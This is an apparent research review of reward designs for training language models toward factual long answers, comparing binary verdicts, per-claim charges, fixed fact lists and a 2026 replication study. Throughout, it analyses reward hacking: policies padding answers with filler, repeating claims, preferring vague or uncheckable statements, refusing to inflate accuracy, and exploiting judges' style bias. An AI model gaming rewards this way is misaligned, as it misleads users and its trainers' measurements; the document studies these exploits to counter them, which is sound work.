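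This is an advantage over a score that also ranks the passing answers, because padding a passing answer doesn't raise its reward. But it doesn't keep answers the same length. Suppose the original model writes twenty claims half the time and four claims the other half, and each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing. The long answers pass 36% of the time and the short ones 81%, so about 31% of the answers that pass are long.

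The same calculation explains the refusals. If the original model declines a hard question 2% of the time, and its attempts pass only 1% of the time, about two thirds of the answers that pass the filter are refusals. That refusal rate seems about right for a question the model can't answer.

A real model cannot represent the filtered distribution exactly, and Dymetman argues that a weak penalty can then favor a policy far from it. Training scores each policy by its pass rate minus β times its distance from the original model. In a toy case with five possible answers, three of them valid, one policy passes 93% of the time and stays close to the filtered distribution. Another passes 98% of the time but almost always gives the same valid answer. The second policy scores higher once β falls below about 0.06. When a model writes biographies, the answers that pass most easily are usually short.

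Tong Chen and colleagues saw something like this. With β at 0.001, their policy wrote brief, uninformative answers, and its win rate on AlpacaEval fell. Raising β to 0.003 restored the content. But their training settings list 0.001 for the main 8B model and 0.003 for the 4B one. Perhaps they tested β on the smaller model, or early stopping protected the larger one, since they ended a run when any ability test dropped by more than 10%. Either way, a threefold change in β determined whether the answers were useful, so anyone who reuses the reward has to tune β and monitor answer length.

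### Three variants and how the policy exploited them

The first variant kept VeriScore but converted it to a pass-or-fail score with a precision threshold of 0.5. This again rewards padding in answers below the threshold. The untrained model's average biography, with 8.8 correct claims out of 30, would pass if it added thirteen correct filler claims. Once an answer passes, the policy gains nothing by removing the remaining errors. Tong Chen and colleagues report that this reward stayed sensitive to answer style and that general quality fell.

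A second variant used the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict. They tried it because every answer gets the same score when the search returns only irrelevant pages, so a failed search doesn't favour one answer over another. But the padding rule still applies, and here any claim counts in the answer's favour if nothing contradicts it, even an invented detail that no page mentions. The policy learned to write correct statements that were less relevant to the question, and its AlpacaEval score dropped.

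In the third variant, the same verifier read the whole answer but rated its confidence that the answer contained no error from 0 to 10. An answer could therefore score higher by looking more reliable, even with the same facts. Tong Chen and colleagues found that the policy exploited the verifier's tendency to rate certain styles higher. A plain quality judge was an even worse guide to accuracy. In one of their examples, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1.

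They conclude that the method works because it judges the answer as a whole and gives no partial credit. The third variant supports the point about partial credit, since it differs from the main reward mostly in allowing it. The case for judging the answer as a whole is weaker, because no variant splits the answer into claims and gives a reward of 1 only if the evidence contradicts none of them. Wang and colleagues did use an all-or-nothing reward with separate claims, and their policies wrote very short answers, but other differences between the experiments could explain that.

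### Silent passages and false alarms

Tong Chen and colleagues define a correct answer as one that the evidence fully supports, but they instruct their verifier to give full marks to any answer the passages don't contradict. If the painter's biography includes an invented 1911 exhibition and the saved pages don't mention her exhibitions, the answer still earns 1. The invention adds no reward, so training doesn't encourage the policy to add more such details. But the policy can gain by replacing a date that might be wrong with a claim that no page discusses.

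The retrieved pages are more likely to lack evidence on some claims than on others because of how they were gathered. A search based on the reference answer finds pages about the facts in that answer, so there is less evidence on anything else the policy writes about. Longer answers also have less evidence per claim. An answer with thirty claims is checked against eight passages in total, whereas the VeriScore baseline retrieved up to four shorter passages for each claim. In theory, a false claim in a long answer could therefore go undetected because the passage that contradicts it is not among the eight. The earlier calculation assumed that adding a claim leaves the other claims' chances unchanged. If filler draws evidence away from a risky claim, padding could be rewarded again.

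The biography results suggest that this did not happen on a large scale. The test used a different checker from the one in training and counted a claim as wrong if the evidence did not support it. If the policy had mainly swapped contradicted claims for uncheckable ones, the number of unsupported claims would have stayed high instead of falling from about 21 to 5. The remaining five may well include claims that the training passages did not address.

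Wrongly rejecting a true claim lowers the expected reward much more under the binary reward than under precision. Suppose the verifier wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, and an answer contains thirty claims, all true. Precision would average 0.98, but under the binary reward the answer passes only about 55% of the time. A true answer with eight claims passes about 85% of the time, so the policy learns to write less even if everything it would have written is correct. Tong Chen and colleagues call their reward robust to noise. It is less exposed to one common kind, because a failed search doesn't count against the answer, but a false contradiction, though rarer, removes the whole reward.

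### Was VeriScore at its best?

The comparison with VeriScore is weak evidence against Xilun Chen's method because the baseline does not seem to have used his group's full reward. Tong Chen and colleagues describe splitting the answer, retrieving passages and verifying the claims, but mention no term for detail and no relevance judge. Their baseline therefore resembles Xilun Chen's precision-only run, whose low win rate recovered once the reward included the relevance term. The fall in AlpacaEval from 54.7 to 42.2 is good independent evidence that rewarding precision alone makes answers worse, but it does not show whether the binary reward beats the full reward, which was meant to prevent this.

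The VeriScore run was also shorter than the others, which typically ran for 2,000 steps. It was stopped after 1,000 to limit the damage to other abilities. More training would probably have lowered its AlpacaEval score further, but might also have closed the three-point gap in hallucination.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, offer a closer comparison, because their VeriScore reward includes both extra terms. They trained five models with the VeriScore reward and with a binary reward, then scored them with VeriScore's F1 on five sets of questions. For each model, the average scores under the two rewards differed by at most 0.7 points. The untrained Qwen3-8B scored 65.63, the VeriScore-trained version 65.16 and the binary-trained version 65.76.

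On precision alone, the binary reward does slightly better for that model, at 62.7% compared with 60.3% for VeriScore and 60.2% without training. But recall fell from 79.4% to 76.2%, and the large gain on biographies did not reappear, with precision there at 30.7% before training and 29.6% after. Improvement on the biography test was possible, since Luo and colleagues' own method, which teaches the model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or not and to answer from the reliable steps, reached 45.6%.

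This is a serious failure to replicate, but not a conclusive one. Luo and colleagues ran the binary reward as a baseline for their own method, and the result depends so much on β that an unsuitable value could erase it. Some of their other gains are hard to attribute to either reward. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 61.5 to about 68 under both rewards, entirely through higher recall, although the binary reward gives no credit for additional facts. The Llama models also had preliminary training in reasoning, which may have made their answers fuller.

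Amatya and colleagues reran five methods on a common test in October 2026 but did not include the binary reward.

### When silence also fails the answer

*From Refuse to Richness* tests a stricter version, which gives a reward of 1 only if the answer contains no contradicted or unsupported sentence. An answer now fails if it includes any detail that no source mentions, whether invented or true. The study also tries two additions. One gives credit for the number of supported sentences and for beating the original model's answer, as Xilun Chen's reward does. The other replaces the sentence count with a checklist of points that a good answer to that question should cover, and gives the all-or-nothing verdict half the total weight.

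The table shows how two small models changed. "Fully supported" is the share of answers that pass the strict check, and the last column is the win rate against a fixed model on creative-writing requests.

| Model and reward | Fully supported | Checklist coverage | Factual sentences | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Strict verdict only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 10.8% |
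| With sentence count and relevance | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| With checklist and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, untrained | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 | 4.6% |
| Strict verdict only | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 | 1.6% |
| With sentence count and relevance | 49.6% | 0.223 | 8.9 | 2.4% |
| With checklist and relevance | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 | 5.8% |

Used alone, the strict verdict raised the share of fully supported answers by a factor of about two or more, but both models wrote less and covered fewer of the important points. The DeepSeek model's coverage fell by more than half. In the biographies in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, by contrast, the number of correct claims held steady. The stricter rule is one likely reason for the difference, because including even one poorly documented fact can lose the model the whole reward.

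Adding the sentence count and the relevance comparison restored length for Qwen but hardly did so for the DeepSeek model. Their weights, 0.1 each, may be too small. Going from nine supported sentences to nineteen adds about 0.07 to the reward and winning the comparison adds 0.1, while a single unsupported sentence lowers the reward by 1. If the ten extra sentences reduce the chance of passing by more than about 17 percentage points, leaving them out gives a higher expected reward.

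With the checklist reward, both models had higher coverage than before training and still passed the strict check more often. Some of the coverage gain is expected because the test checklists are built the same way as those in the reward. Creative-writing scores, which come from a separate judge, also improved, although the DeepSeek model gained only about one point. The approach takes more preparation than the binary reward because, before training, two large models each write a checklist for every question and a third merges them.

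## Removing duplicates, weighting claims and charging for each one, 2026

Other developers still scored each claim separately instead of giving the whole answer one verdict. They tried to stop padding by merging duplicate claims, giving claims different weights, subtracting a fixed penalty for each claim, or counting only the facts on a prepared list.

### Two ways to escape a penalty

*Baichuan-M3* (2026) presents a medical language model that interviews patients and answers health questions. Its developers had trained an earlier version with rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain. Once that model met the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details to earn the remaining points, which raised the risk of false statements. The new version's reward therefore also depends on the accuracy of individual claims. A small model splits each answer into claims, and a search agent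 consults clinical guidelines and other medical sources and labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain.

The simplest way to use these labels is to subtract the share of false claims from the reward for the medical task:

R = M − αF.

Here M is the task reward, F is the fraction of claims that are false, and α sets the strength of the penalty. *Baichuan-M3* names two ways to exploit this formula, one of which is dilution. If three of an answer's ten claims are false, F is 0.3. If the model adds twenty true statements of little value, F falls to 0.1, but the patient still reads the same three errors. Since F is one minus precision, dilution is the same as padding and follows the same rule.

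The other is conservatism, where the model shortens its answers to avoid the penalty and stops attempting harder reasoning that might produce mistakes. A measure such as a length penalty would discourage dilution but encourage conservatism, so the developers dealt with the two exploits separately.

### Clusters and weights

Against dilution, an encoder model turns every claim and every sentence of the answer into a vector, so that statements with similar meanings get similar vectors. Claims with very similar vectors form a cluster, and only one claim from each cluster counts. That claim c receives a weight,

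w(c) = the highest cosine similarity between c and any sentence in the answer.

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. F then becomes the total weight of refuted and uncertain claims divided by the total weight of all claims.

Clustering groups repeated claims together, so if the model restates one of its ten claims twenty times, F stays at 0.3. The splitter also has instructions to drop duplicates, which adds a second filter against repetition.

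The weights are less convincing. They are meant to penalize errors in the main diagnostic statements more than errors in marginal remarks, but the formula compares each claim only with the answer's sentences, never with the question. The splitter took every claim from one of those sentences, so a claim from a sentence with a single fact is almost identical to that sentence and gets a weight near 1. Claims from a sentence with five facts each resemble it less and get lower weights.

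Suppose the ten original claims each have a weight of 0.8, and the model adds twenty different easy facts in short sentences, each with a weight of 0.95. F falls from 0.30 to 2.4/27, or 0.09, slightly lower than without weights. A policy could also reduce the penalty for a doubtful claim by placing it in a long, crowded sentence. Core's surprise-based weights at least separate trivia from information.

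### Verdicts borrowed from similar claims

One round of training can produce thousands of claims, too many to search for individually, so *Baichuan-M3* stores verdicts and reuses them. A new claim gets the verdict of a stored claim that matches it word for word or, if there is none, of one with a similar vector. The share of claims with a stored match rose from under 40% early in training to about 80%, which cut outside searches by roughly 85%.

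The developers acknowledge that the second kind of match can treat claims with slightly different dosages as the same. Suppose one answer gives a drug's daily maximum as 4 grams and another gives it as 8. If the agent has already confirmed the first claim, the second can inherit its "supported" label. Both answers then receive the same credit, so training cannot teach the model which dose is right.

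The stated remedy is the same clustering and weighting, which seems unlikely to help because clustering also relies on vectors and could merge the same two dosages. However, the final tests ran live searches rather than using stored verdicts, so errors of this kind should have appeared in the published results.

### A penalty that spares weak answers

Against conservatism, the penalty applies in full only to answers that already do well on the medical task. The fixed α becomes a variable λ that depends on M:

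R = M − λF.

M runs from 0 to 1. At an M of 0.75, λ is below 0.01, but λ reaches 0.5 at an M of 0.85 and exceeds 0.99 at 0.95. A weak answer therefore loses almost nothing for its false claims, which leaves the model free to attempt difficult reasoning.

This means that improving the medical content can lower the total reward. If F is 0.3, raising M from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers the total from about 0.78 to about 0.62. In the middle of the range, a better task score raises the total only if F is below 0.08. The problem was probably small in practice, because only 8.3% of the model's claims were refuted or uncertain even without the factuality reward.

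With the factuality reward, refuted claims fell from 4.68% to 2.45% and uncertain ones from 3.64% to 2.07%. The score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell only slightly, from 66.2 to 65.1.

A second experiment compared three rewards from the same starting point. When the reward covered only the medical task, the hallucination rate rose to about 8%. Adding the ordinary penalty with a fixed α lowered the rate but greatly reduced the HealthBench score. The full design had a hallucination rate of about 3.5% and a score of about 0.665, close to the 0.68 of the model trained on the task alone.

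These results are good evidence that the design prevents conservatism, but they provide little evidence about dilution. The fixed penalty failed because it made the model too cautious, with no report that the model filled answers with easy facts. The test divides by the total number of claims, so filler would also lower the measured hallucination rate. The experiment introduced the clusters, weights and variable penalty together, so it cannot show what each contributed.

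### A fixed charge for each claim

A reward that adds up claims, instead of averaging them, has no denominator to dilute. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, train a model to reason about a question and then write its own numbered list of claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. VeriScore's verifier checks the claims. The reward is

r = Σ(zₖ − ε),

where zₖ is 1 if claim k is correct and 0 if it is not, and ε is a charge that every claim incurs. In the main experiments ε is 0.6, so a correct claim earns 0.4 and an incorrect one costs 0.6.

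If a new claim has probability q of being correct, adding it changes the expected reward by q − ε. The claim therefore pays when

q > ε,

whatever the precision of the rest of the answer. With ε at 0.6, the bar is 60% for weak and strong answers alike. The charge also discourages very short answers without a budget K, because dropping a claim that is likely to be correct forfeits 0.4.

The painter's original biography, with six true claims and four false ones, gets a reward of 6 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.6, which is zero. Correcting two of the errors raises the reward to 2.0. Adding ten obvious facts instead raises it to 4.0, as does restating one true fact ten times. The charge discourages poor guesses, but padding still raises the reward more than correcting errors does.

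A fixed penalty per claim makes padding worse in one respect, because the seventieth platitude adds as much to the reward as the first, whereas under precision each one adds less than the one before.

The penalty for each claim also favours vague claims. An example in the training prompt, again about the Haymarket Riot, gives a confidence of 0.4 to the claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before and 0.95 to the claim that they killed several. If those confidences are accurate, the precise claim lowers the reward by 0.2 on average and the vague one raises it by 0.35.

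### Which rule would stop a repeat?

Besides the penalty for each claim, Liu and Wang give a flat −1 to any answer that has the wrong format or fails any of three checks by a language model. The model checks that each claim is verifiable, that the list of claims faithfully restates the reasoning, and that the answer is relevant to the question.

The relevance check uses the judge prompt from the three-term reward of Xilun Chen and colleagues, but failing it lowers the reward much more here. Adding ten off-topic facts to the painter's biography would raise its reward from 0 to 4.0 if it passed the check, but lower it to −1 if it failed. If the original was certain to pass, the padding raises the expected reward as long as the judge rejects the padded answer less than 80% of the time. Under Chen's reward, the same padding raised the reward even if the judge was certain to reject the answer.

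None of the checks deals with repetition. A repeated claim is as verifiable as the original, and it is faithful as long as the reasoning repeats it too. The relevance judge has instructions to ignore length, and it reads a fluent answer that a model writes from the claim list. The model may merge duplicates as it writes, so the judge would not see them, but the verifier would still credit each copy on the list.

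In one of Liu and Wang's prompts, claim 7 of a sample answer is that most lithium-ion batteries last around 300 to 500 charge cycles, and claim 9 is almost the same. The prompt marks both as correct, so the reward formula would give them 0.8 in total instead of 0.4. The policy also chooses how finely to split its claims, so it could present a sentence with three facts as one claim worth 0.4 or as three claims worth 1.2 in total.

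The published results do not show whether the policy learned to do either. On biographies, accuracy rose from 45.7% for the original Llama model to 65.9%, compared with 47.1% for Chen's method. Most of this gain came before the stage that used the per-claim penalty. Accuracy had already reached 64.7% after an earlier stage, which taught the model to give low confidence to claims it was likely to get wrong. A filter removes claims with confidence below 0.8 before scoring. On two other sets of questions, the stage with the penalty added 0.4 and 1.9 points.

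Accuracy here is the share of claims on the model's own list that are correct, so repeating correct claims could raise it. Liu and Wang also measured recall against prepared reference facts. Repetition cannot raise recall, and they report that it stayed competitive with the original model's. At ε = 1, where no claim can earn a positive reward, the model became too cautious and recall fell.

### Charging for repetition itself

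A separate penalty could target repeats directly. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) does this for the written reasoning of small models. For each new sentence, a program finds the most similar earlier sentence. If the similarity is above a threshold, the new sentence is penalized as a restatement. The penalty is one unit for the first restatement of a given sentence, two for the second, and so on. But each earlier sentence has its own count, so if each paraphrase is closest to the paraphrase before it, the penalty stays at one unit.

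The effect of a repetition penalty also depends on where it is applied. In a separate experiment on patient interviews, *Baichuan-M3* reports that a reward for the whole conversation led the model to ask redundant questions. Applying a repetition penalty to the whole conversation reduced these questions but made the interviews much less logical. Penalising only the exchange that contained the repetition avoided most of that damage.

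Simpler methods match wording. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (2026) describes a reward for staying faithful to a source document. When the developers saw the model exploit this reward, they added a penalty for excessive overlap between word sequences, and later another for repetitive patterns. Like the hedging discount in *ClaimDiff-RL*, these penalties work only on wording that the program can recognise.

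### A list fixed in advance

Padding works because the policy's own claims determine the denominator. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by fixing a list of facts for each question before training starts.

They have the untrained model answer each question eight times, split the answers into claims and check them against Wikipedia. This leaves about 35 to 38 supported claims per question. A language model then removes duplicates and unimportant claims, which reduces the list to about ten or eleven. During training, a verifier marks each listed fact as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. If the counts are A, B and C, two parts of the reward are

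list recall = A/(A + B + C) and list precision = A/(A + B).

Suppose the painter's list has ten facts, and an answer gives four correctly, contradicts one and omits five. The answer's list recall is 0.40 and its list precision is 0.80. Adding ten platitudes changes neither number, because none of them is on the list. Restating a listed fact doesn't change them either, because the verifier marks each fact on the list only once.

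False claims that are not on the list, such as an invented exhibition in the painter's biography, don't lower the two list scores either. The reward therefore includes a third part, a truthfulness score. A model trained on verified claims estimates the probability that each claim in the answer is true, and the score is the average of these estimates. Averaging makes dilution possible again. If six of the painter's claims score 0.9 and four score 0.3, the average is 0.66, and adding ten platitudes at 0.99 raises it to about 0.83. At the weight Li and colleagues chose, that adds 0.08 to the reward, more than the answer would gain on the two list scores by covering two more facts.

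The table shows how different combinations affected Qwen2.5-14B. Precision and recall come from LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. The last two columns are win rates against the original model on two other sets.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | Win rate, LongFact | Win rate, Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 66.1% | – | – |
| List only | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% | 81.5% |
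| Truthfulness only | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% | 15.3% |
| Both | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% | 65.5% |

With the list alone, the model covered more but precision fell slightly, possibly because it could make false claims outside the list without penalty. With truthfulness alone, it became accurate but lost coverage and quality. Combining the two improved both precision and recall.

In a closer test of the list, Li and colleagues started from another version of the model and trained one copy on their own reward, which uses the list, and another on FActScore plus the number of claims. On LongFact, the copy trained with the list had slightly higher precision (78.3% against 75.7%) and recall (66.8% against 65.2%). Its win rate was 79.3%, against 70.3% for the other copy.

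These tests do not measure filler. Their recall counts supported claims up to a budget K, so platitudes raise it even though they don't raise the list recall used in training. The judge's prompt contains no instruction to disregard length, which might help longer answers win. In one published example, the trained model's answer about the lawyer Amal Clooney is several times as long as the original. It has more facts, but its sections on her "Impact and Legacy" and on challenges and criticisms are mostly generalities. The reward penalizes length only from 850 tokens (several hundred words), and responses in the main run levelled off at about 700 tokens.

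A list can also be incomplete. It contains only facts that the untrained model stated in eight attempts and that Wikipedia supports, so it omits true details found only in, say, a parish archive. Li and colleagues tried a version of the truthfulness score that covers only claims missing from the list and gives full marks if there are none. This should discourage answers from making claims that aren't on the list, but most results were slightly worse. They attribute this to gaps in the lists, which left the less reliable truthfulness model to judge true claims.

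### No credit for what the question already says

Neither clustering nor a penalty for each claim tests whether a true statement is informative. For every method that gave long answers, Amatya and colleagues found filler claims in about two fifths of those answers. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, October 2026) tested a fix for one kind of filler in answers that a model writes from supplied passages. The method scores sentences instead of claims.

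They first trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO to raise the share of supported sentences. The model learned to copy more, raising the copied share of its text from 38.8% to 72.8%, and its answers shrank from 74 words to 14. Attempts to stop the copying led to other exploits. A penalty for diverging from the original model kept copying near its starting level, but refusals rose from 6.1% to 14.7%. A penalty on copying cut the copied share to 11.8%, but the model then declined to answer 64.5% of questions, and 67.4% of its sentences were empty.

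Pham and colleagues call a sentence vacuous if the checker accepts it when shown only the question. In an answer about a song, "The song was released" would be vacuous. Their reward gives a sentence credit only if the model did not copy it, it is not vacuous and the passages support it. Training compares each sentence with all the sentences in the sampled answers, so a vacuous sentence never benefits from the good sentences around it, whereas it would if the whole answer shared one score.

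Averaged over five sets of questions, the share of empty sentences fell from 27.9% to 13.3%, and supported sentences in the model's own words rose from 2.2 to 3.0 per answer. Without the test for emptiness, 19.1% of sentences were empty. In a separate check on a Llama model, human annotators found that 33.2% of sentences were unsupported before training and 24.8% after. This evidence is unusually direct because the study measured the exploit itself before and after training. But the reward has no test for duplicates, so a sentence that rewords an earlier one can earn full credit again. An off-topic fact can also earn full credit if it appears in the passages.

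### What each repair leaves

| Repair | What it removes | What it leaves | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, weights and a variable penalty | Gains from repetition; excessive caution | Dilution with different easy facts; confusion between similar dosages | Refuted claims 4.68% → 2.45%; HealthBench 66.2 → 65.1 |
| Fixed charge per claim | Gains from poor guesses and very short answers | Repetition, fine splitting and safe filler that passes the relevance check | Biography accuracy 64.7% → 65.9% in the stage with the charge |
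| Fixed list plus truthfulness score | Gains on the list scores from filler and repetition | Dilution of the truthfulness score | LongWiki precision 43.5% → 55.2%; recall 66.1% → 68.1% |
| Credit per sentence | Credit for copied and empty sentences | Repetition in new words; off-topic facts from the passages | Empty sentences 27.9% → 13.3% |

Some of these repairs would work better together. If a program merged duplicates before applying the fixed charge, the second battery claim would earn nothing. But ten different platitudes would still earn almost 0.4 each unless the reward also compared them with the question or with a list of what the answer should contain.

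## Five training methods tested with one checker, October 2026

Nearly every result so far comes from the group that designed the method, and each group chose its own base model, questions and checker. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues compared five published methods. They first rebuilt each method in a setting close to its original one, then trained all five again on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and scored the long answers with one checker, VeriScore. With two small exceptions, none of the trained models did significantly better than the original model.

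Two of the methods train offline on stored answers. FLAME (Lin and colleagues) uses pairs of answers ranked by factuality. FactAlign (Huang and Chen, 2024) labels whole answers and single sentences as good or bad. The other three use online reinforcement learning. FactGRPO is Amatya's name for the three-term reward that Xilun Chen and colleagues designed. KnowRL (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for a correct final answer and gives partial credit for supported facts in its reasoning. FAITH (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether the model knows the answer to a question, adds that estimate to the prompt, and includes it in the reward.

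None of the five methods reproduced in full, though some parts did. The rebuilt FLAME beat ordinary training by 2.6 points of FActScore on biographies, compared with the published 5.6. Its win rate against the ordinarily trained model was 37.7%, well below the published 51.2%, possibly because Amatya and colleagues had to replace the original reward models, which Lin and colleagues never released. FactAlign's released model held up better, making 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than its base model. Training on claim scores can therefore improve both counts. When Amatya and colleagues applied FactAlign's training to a smaller model, without the general-purpose data included in the original, the model's score fell.

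### Almost no gain over the untrained model

The common test had four parts. SimpleQA has short questions with one correct answer, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite popular misconceptions. For long answers, Amatya and colleagues used 490 biographies and 248 fact-seeking instructions from a general set. The table gives percentages. SimpleQA answers are counted as wrong if they were neither correct nor refusals.

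| Model | SimpleQA, correct | SimpleQA, wrong | TruthfulQA, correct | Precision, biographies | Precision, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4 | 15.4 | 41.6 | 35.1 | 61.8 |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 11.7 | 42.4 | 33.8 | 62.1 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 15.5 | 43.5 | 34.3 | 59.8 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 14.6 | 40.3 | 28.1 | 58.2 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 34.2 | 62.4 |
| FAITH | 4.9 | 95.1 | 17.0 | 37.4 | 10.1 |

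Both exceptions concern biographies, and both appear only after a language model has filtered out claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question. FAITH's filtered precision was 37.2%, against 28.3% for the untrained model, but its biographies contained 0.4 supported claims on average. FactGRPO's filtered F1@20 was 0.342, against 0.325. That gain is tiny, and though significant under the chosen settings, it is not significant if the recall budget K is 23 instead of 20.

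A test that can detect a difference of 0.017 would not have missed gains of ten or twenty points, so the retrained models did not improve much. It is less clear whether the methods are the reason. Amatya and colleagues ran each method once, on a model with eight billion parameters, and adjusted only a small set of added weights in the alignment stage. FLAME was at a particular disadvantage because it depends on training a model on its own answers, but in the common test the training answers came from the earlier 70-billion-parameter run and from human writers.

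Four of the methods begin with supervised training on example answers. In these, the later reward or preference stage changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points and precision on long answers by less than three. FactGRPO's wrong answers on SimpleQA seem to come mostly from the supervised training, even though its reward gives no credit for refusing, since an answer without claims scores zero for precision. Supervised training cut the share of questions the model refused from 81.2% to 41.6%, and the reward stage left it at 41.4%.

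### KnowRL's score rises as correct answers fall

Ren and colleagues reported that KnowRL raised a small reasoning model's accuracy on SimpleQA from 1.92% to 4.56%. Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on 500 of the questions and found a larger rise, from 2.00% to 5.71%, although the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

The reported accuracy excludes refused questions. The original model refused 10.2% of the questions and answered nine of the other 449 correctly. The trained model refused 93.0% and answered two of the other 35 correctly, so one fewer correct answer would have halved its accuracy.

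Other results from Ren and colleagues show a milder version of the same pattern. They ran the original and trained models five times on SimpleQA. Wrong answers fell from 62.5% to 48.3% of all questions, while refusals rose from 34.3% to 48.9%. Correct answers therefore went from 3.2% to 2.8%. Users benefit from fewer wrong answers, but the model did not learn to recall more facts.

The reward gives 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, an attempt is worth 3p − 1 on average, so answering pays only if p is above two thirds. The partial credit changes this a little. A wrong answer gets back f, the number of supported facts in the model's reasoning divided by 15, up to a maximum of 1. Answering then pays if

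p > (2 − f)/(3 − f).

With fifteen supported facts, the threshold falls from two thirds to one half. The credit is based on the number of supported facts, with no penalty for unsupported ones, so a model with low confidence in its answer can recover up to one point by filling its reasoning with true statements that are easy to produce.

In practice, refusing was the easier way to gain reward. Ren and colleagues chose training questions that a comparable model had failed at the first attempt, so p was probably far below one half for most of them. Four of the five training runs by Amatya and colleagues ended with refusal rates between 97% and 100%. Two of those four used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the rate in the paper, and three skipped the supervised stage. A programming error also cut off the start of the reasoning before the fact check, which roughly halved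 the number of facts found, but fixing it did not prevent the high refusal rates.

The fifth run followed the paper and refused only 0.2% of the time. Its average reward settled at about −0.64, although refusing every question would have earned 1. This exploit was available throughout the run, but the policy did not learn it.

### FAITH's three-word biographies

More simply, FAITH's precision is high because its biographies are too short to leave much room for error. Dong and colleagues train on short reference answers such as names and dates. After the supervised stage, the model's biographies shrank from 274 words to three on average, and they stayed at three after reinforcement learning.

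Amatya and colleagues give an answer with no checkable claims a precision of zero. On the general instructions, most of FAITH's answers had no such claims, and its precision was 10.1%. Leaving those answers out of the average would have raised it to 78.1%, the highest figure in the comparison.

FAITH's reward would also do little to encourage refusals. For an answer y to a question with estimated knowledge state s, it is

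R = 1(y is correct) + u(s),

where the first term is 1 or 0, and u(s) is 2, 1, −1 or −2. The state describes the question, so every answer to that question gets the same u(s). A correct answer therefore always beats a wrong one by exactly one point, and a refusal earns no more than a wrong answer. This fits what happened in the rebuilt version, which almost never refused, although it classed between 17% and 56% of the questions in each test set as unknown.

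The reward also defines "correct" loosely. An answer passes if it contains the reference answer or the reference answer contains it, so a surname alone can pass for a full name. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge that this rule need not favour brevity, and the supervised data are the more direct explanation.

They consider long answers a fair test because Dong and colleagues present FAITH as a general method for improving factuality, but the paper defines the task as giving short answers to factual questions. So the biographies are better evidence about precision as a metric than about FAITH. On short questions, reinforcement learning added an average of 0.33 points of precision, compared with 1.20 in the published version without its final retrieval stage.

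### Filler before and after training

Amatya and colleagues' most serious charge is that models exploit these rewards. As evidence, they cite filler claims, which appeared in 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies for each method that writes long answers. FactGRPO is at the bottom of that range, with filler in 36% of its biographies. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general instructions.

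Filler is the number of supported claims that the relevance filter removes. These figures show that VeriScore gives credit for a lot of filler, but the untrained model wrote plenty of it too. The table leaves out FAITH, whose answers are too short to contain much.

| Model | Filler per biography | Precision lost to the filter | Filler per instruction | Precision lost to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
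| Untrained | 1.4 | 6.8 points | 4.0 | 12.7 points |
| FLAME | 0.9 | 4.4 points | 3.7 | 12.1 points |
| FactAlign | 1.3 | 5.9 points | 3.7 | 11.4 points |
| KnowRL | 1.3 | 4.4 points | 3.9 | 11.1 points |
| FactGRPO | 1.1 | 4.1 points | 4.4 | 15.3 points |

On biographies, the untrained model has the most filler and loses the most precision. On general instructions, FactGRPO has more filler than the others. It also makes fewer supported claims there, so filler is about a quarter of them, compared with a fifth for the untrained model. This is the best sign of learned padding in the study. But the supervised stage might have caused it, and Amatya and colleagues do not report filtered scores for that stage alone.

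FactGRPO's reward rises with filler, and some well-rewarded answers are mostly filler. In one answer, the model says it has no information on the garden designer Diego Suarez, then explains what garden designers do and names a few famous ones. This answer earned 0.93 for factuality, but would have earned zero if it had stopped after the admission. VeriScore split the explanation into four claims: that garden designers plan gardens, consider the climate, consider the soil and aim for a certain look. Those four claims alone would score 4/5, or 0.80.

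Another answer drifted from a humorist called Shaolin to the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. One that drifted from Rangi Te Kanawa to the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa scored 0.67. The judge preferred the original model's answer in each of these cases, but that lowered the score by at most 0.1.

These examples come from a first run in which Amatya and colleagues left out the relevance term by mistake. They repeated the training with the full reward, and both tables show that version. Adding the term made almost no difference. Filler went from 1.1 to 1.0 per biography on the prompts that both versions answered, and from 4.8 to 4.4 on general instructions. The run was so short that this is weak evidence about what the term can do.

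VeriScore handles repetition just as leniently. It extracted bare song titles from a biography of the singer Mindy Smith and marked them as supported claims. Amatya and colleagues give examples of such non-claims and of near-duplicates but do not count either, so the study cannot show whether training made repetition more common.

A more basic problem with calling FactGRPO's result reward hacking is that reward hacking requires the training score to rise. In the first run, the average reward was 0.704 over the first 80 steps and 0.718 over the last 80, while individual batches varied by as much as 0.9. The policy had hardly learned to raise its reward by any means. When Amatya and colleagues scored all the models' answers with each method's reward, FactGRPO scored far higher than the other models on its own reward, but only because their answers lacked the tags that reward requires and received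 −1.

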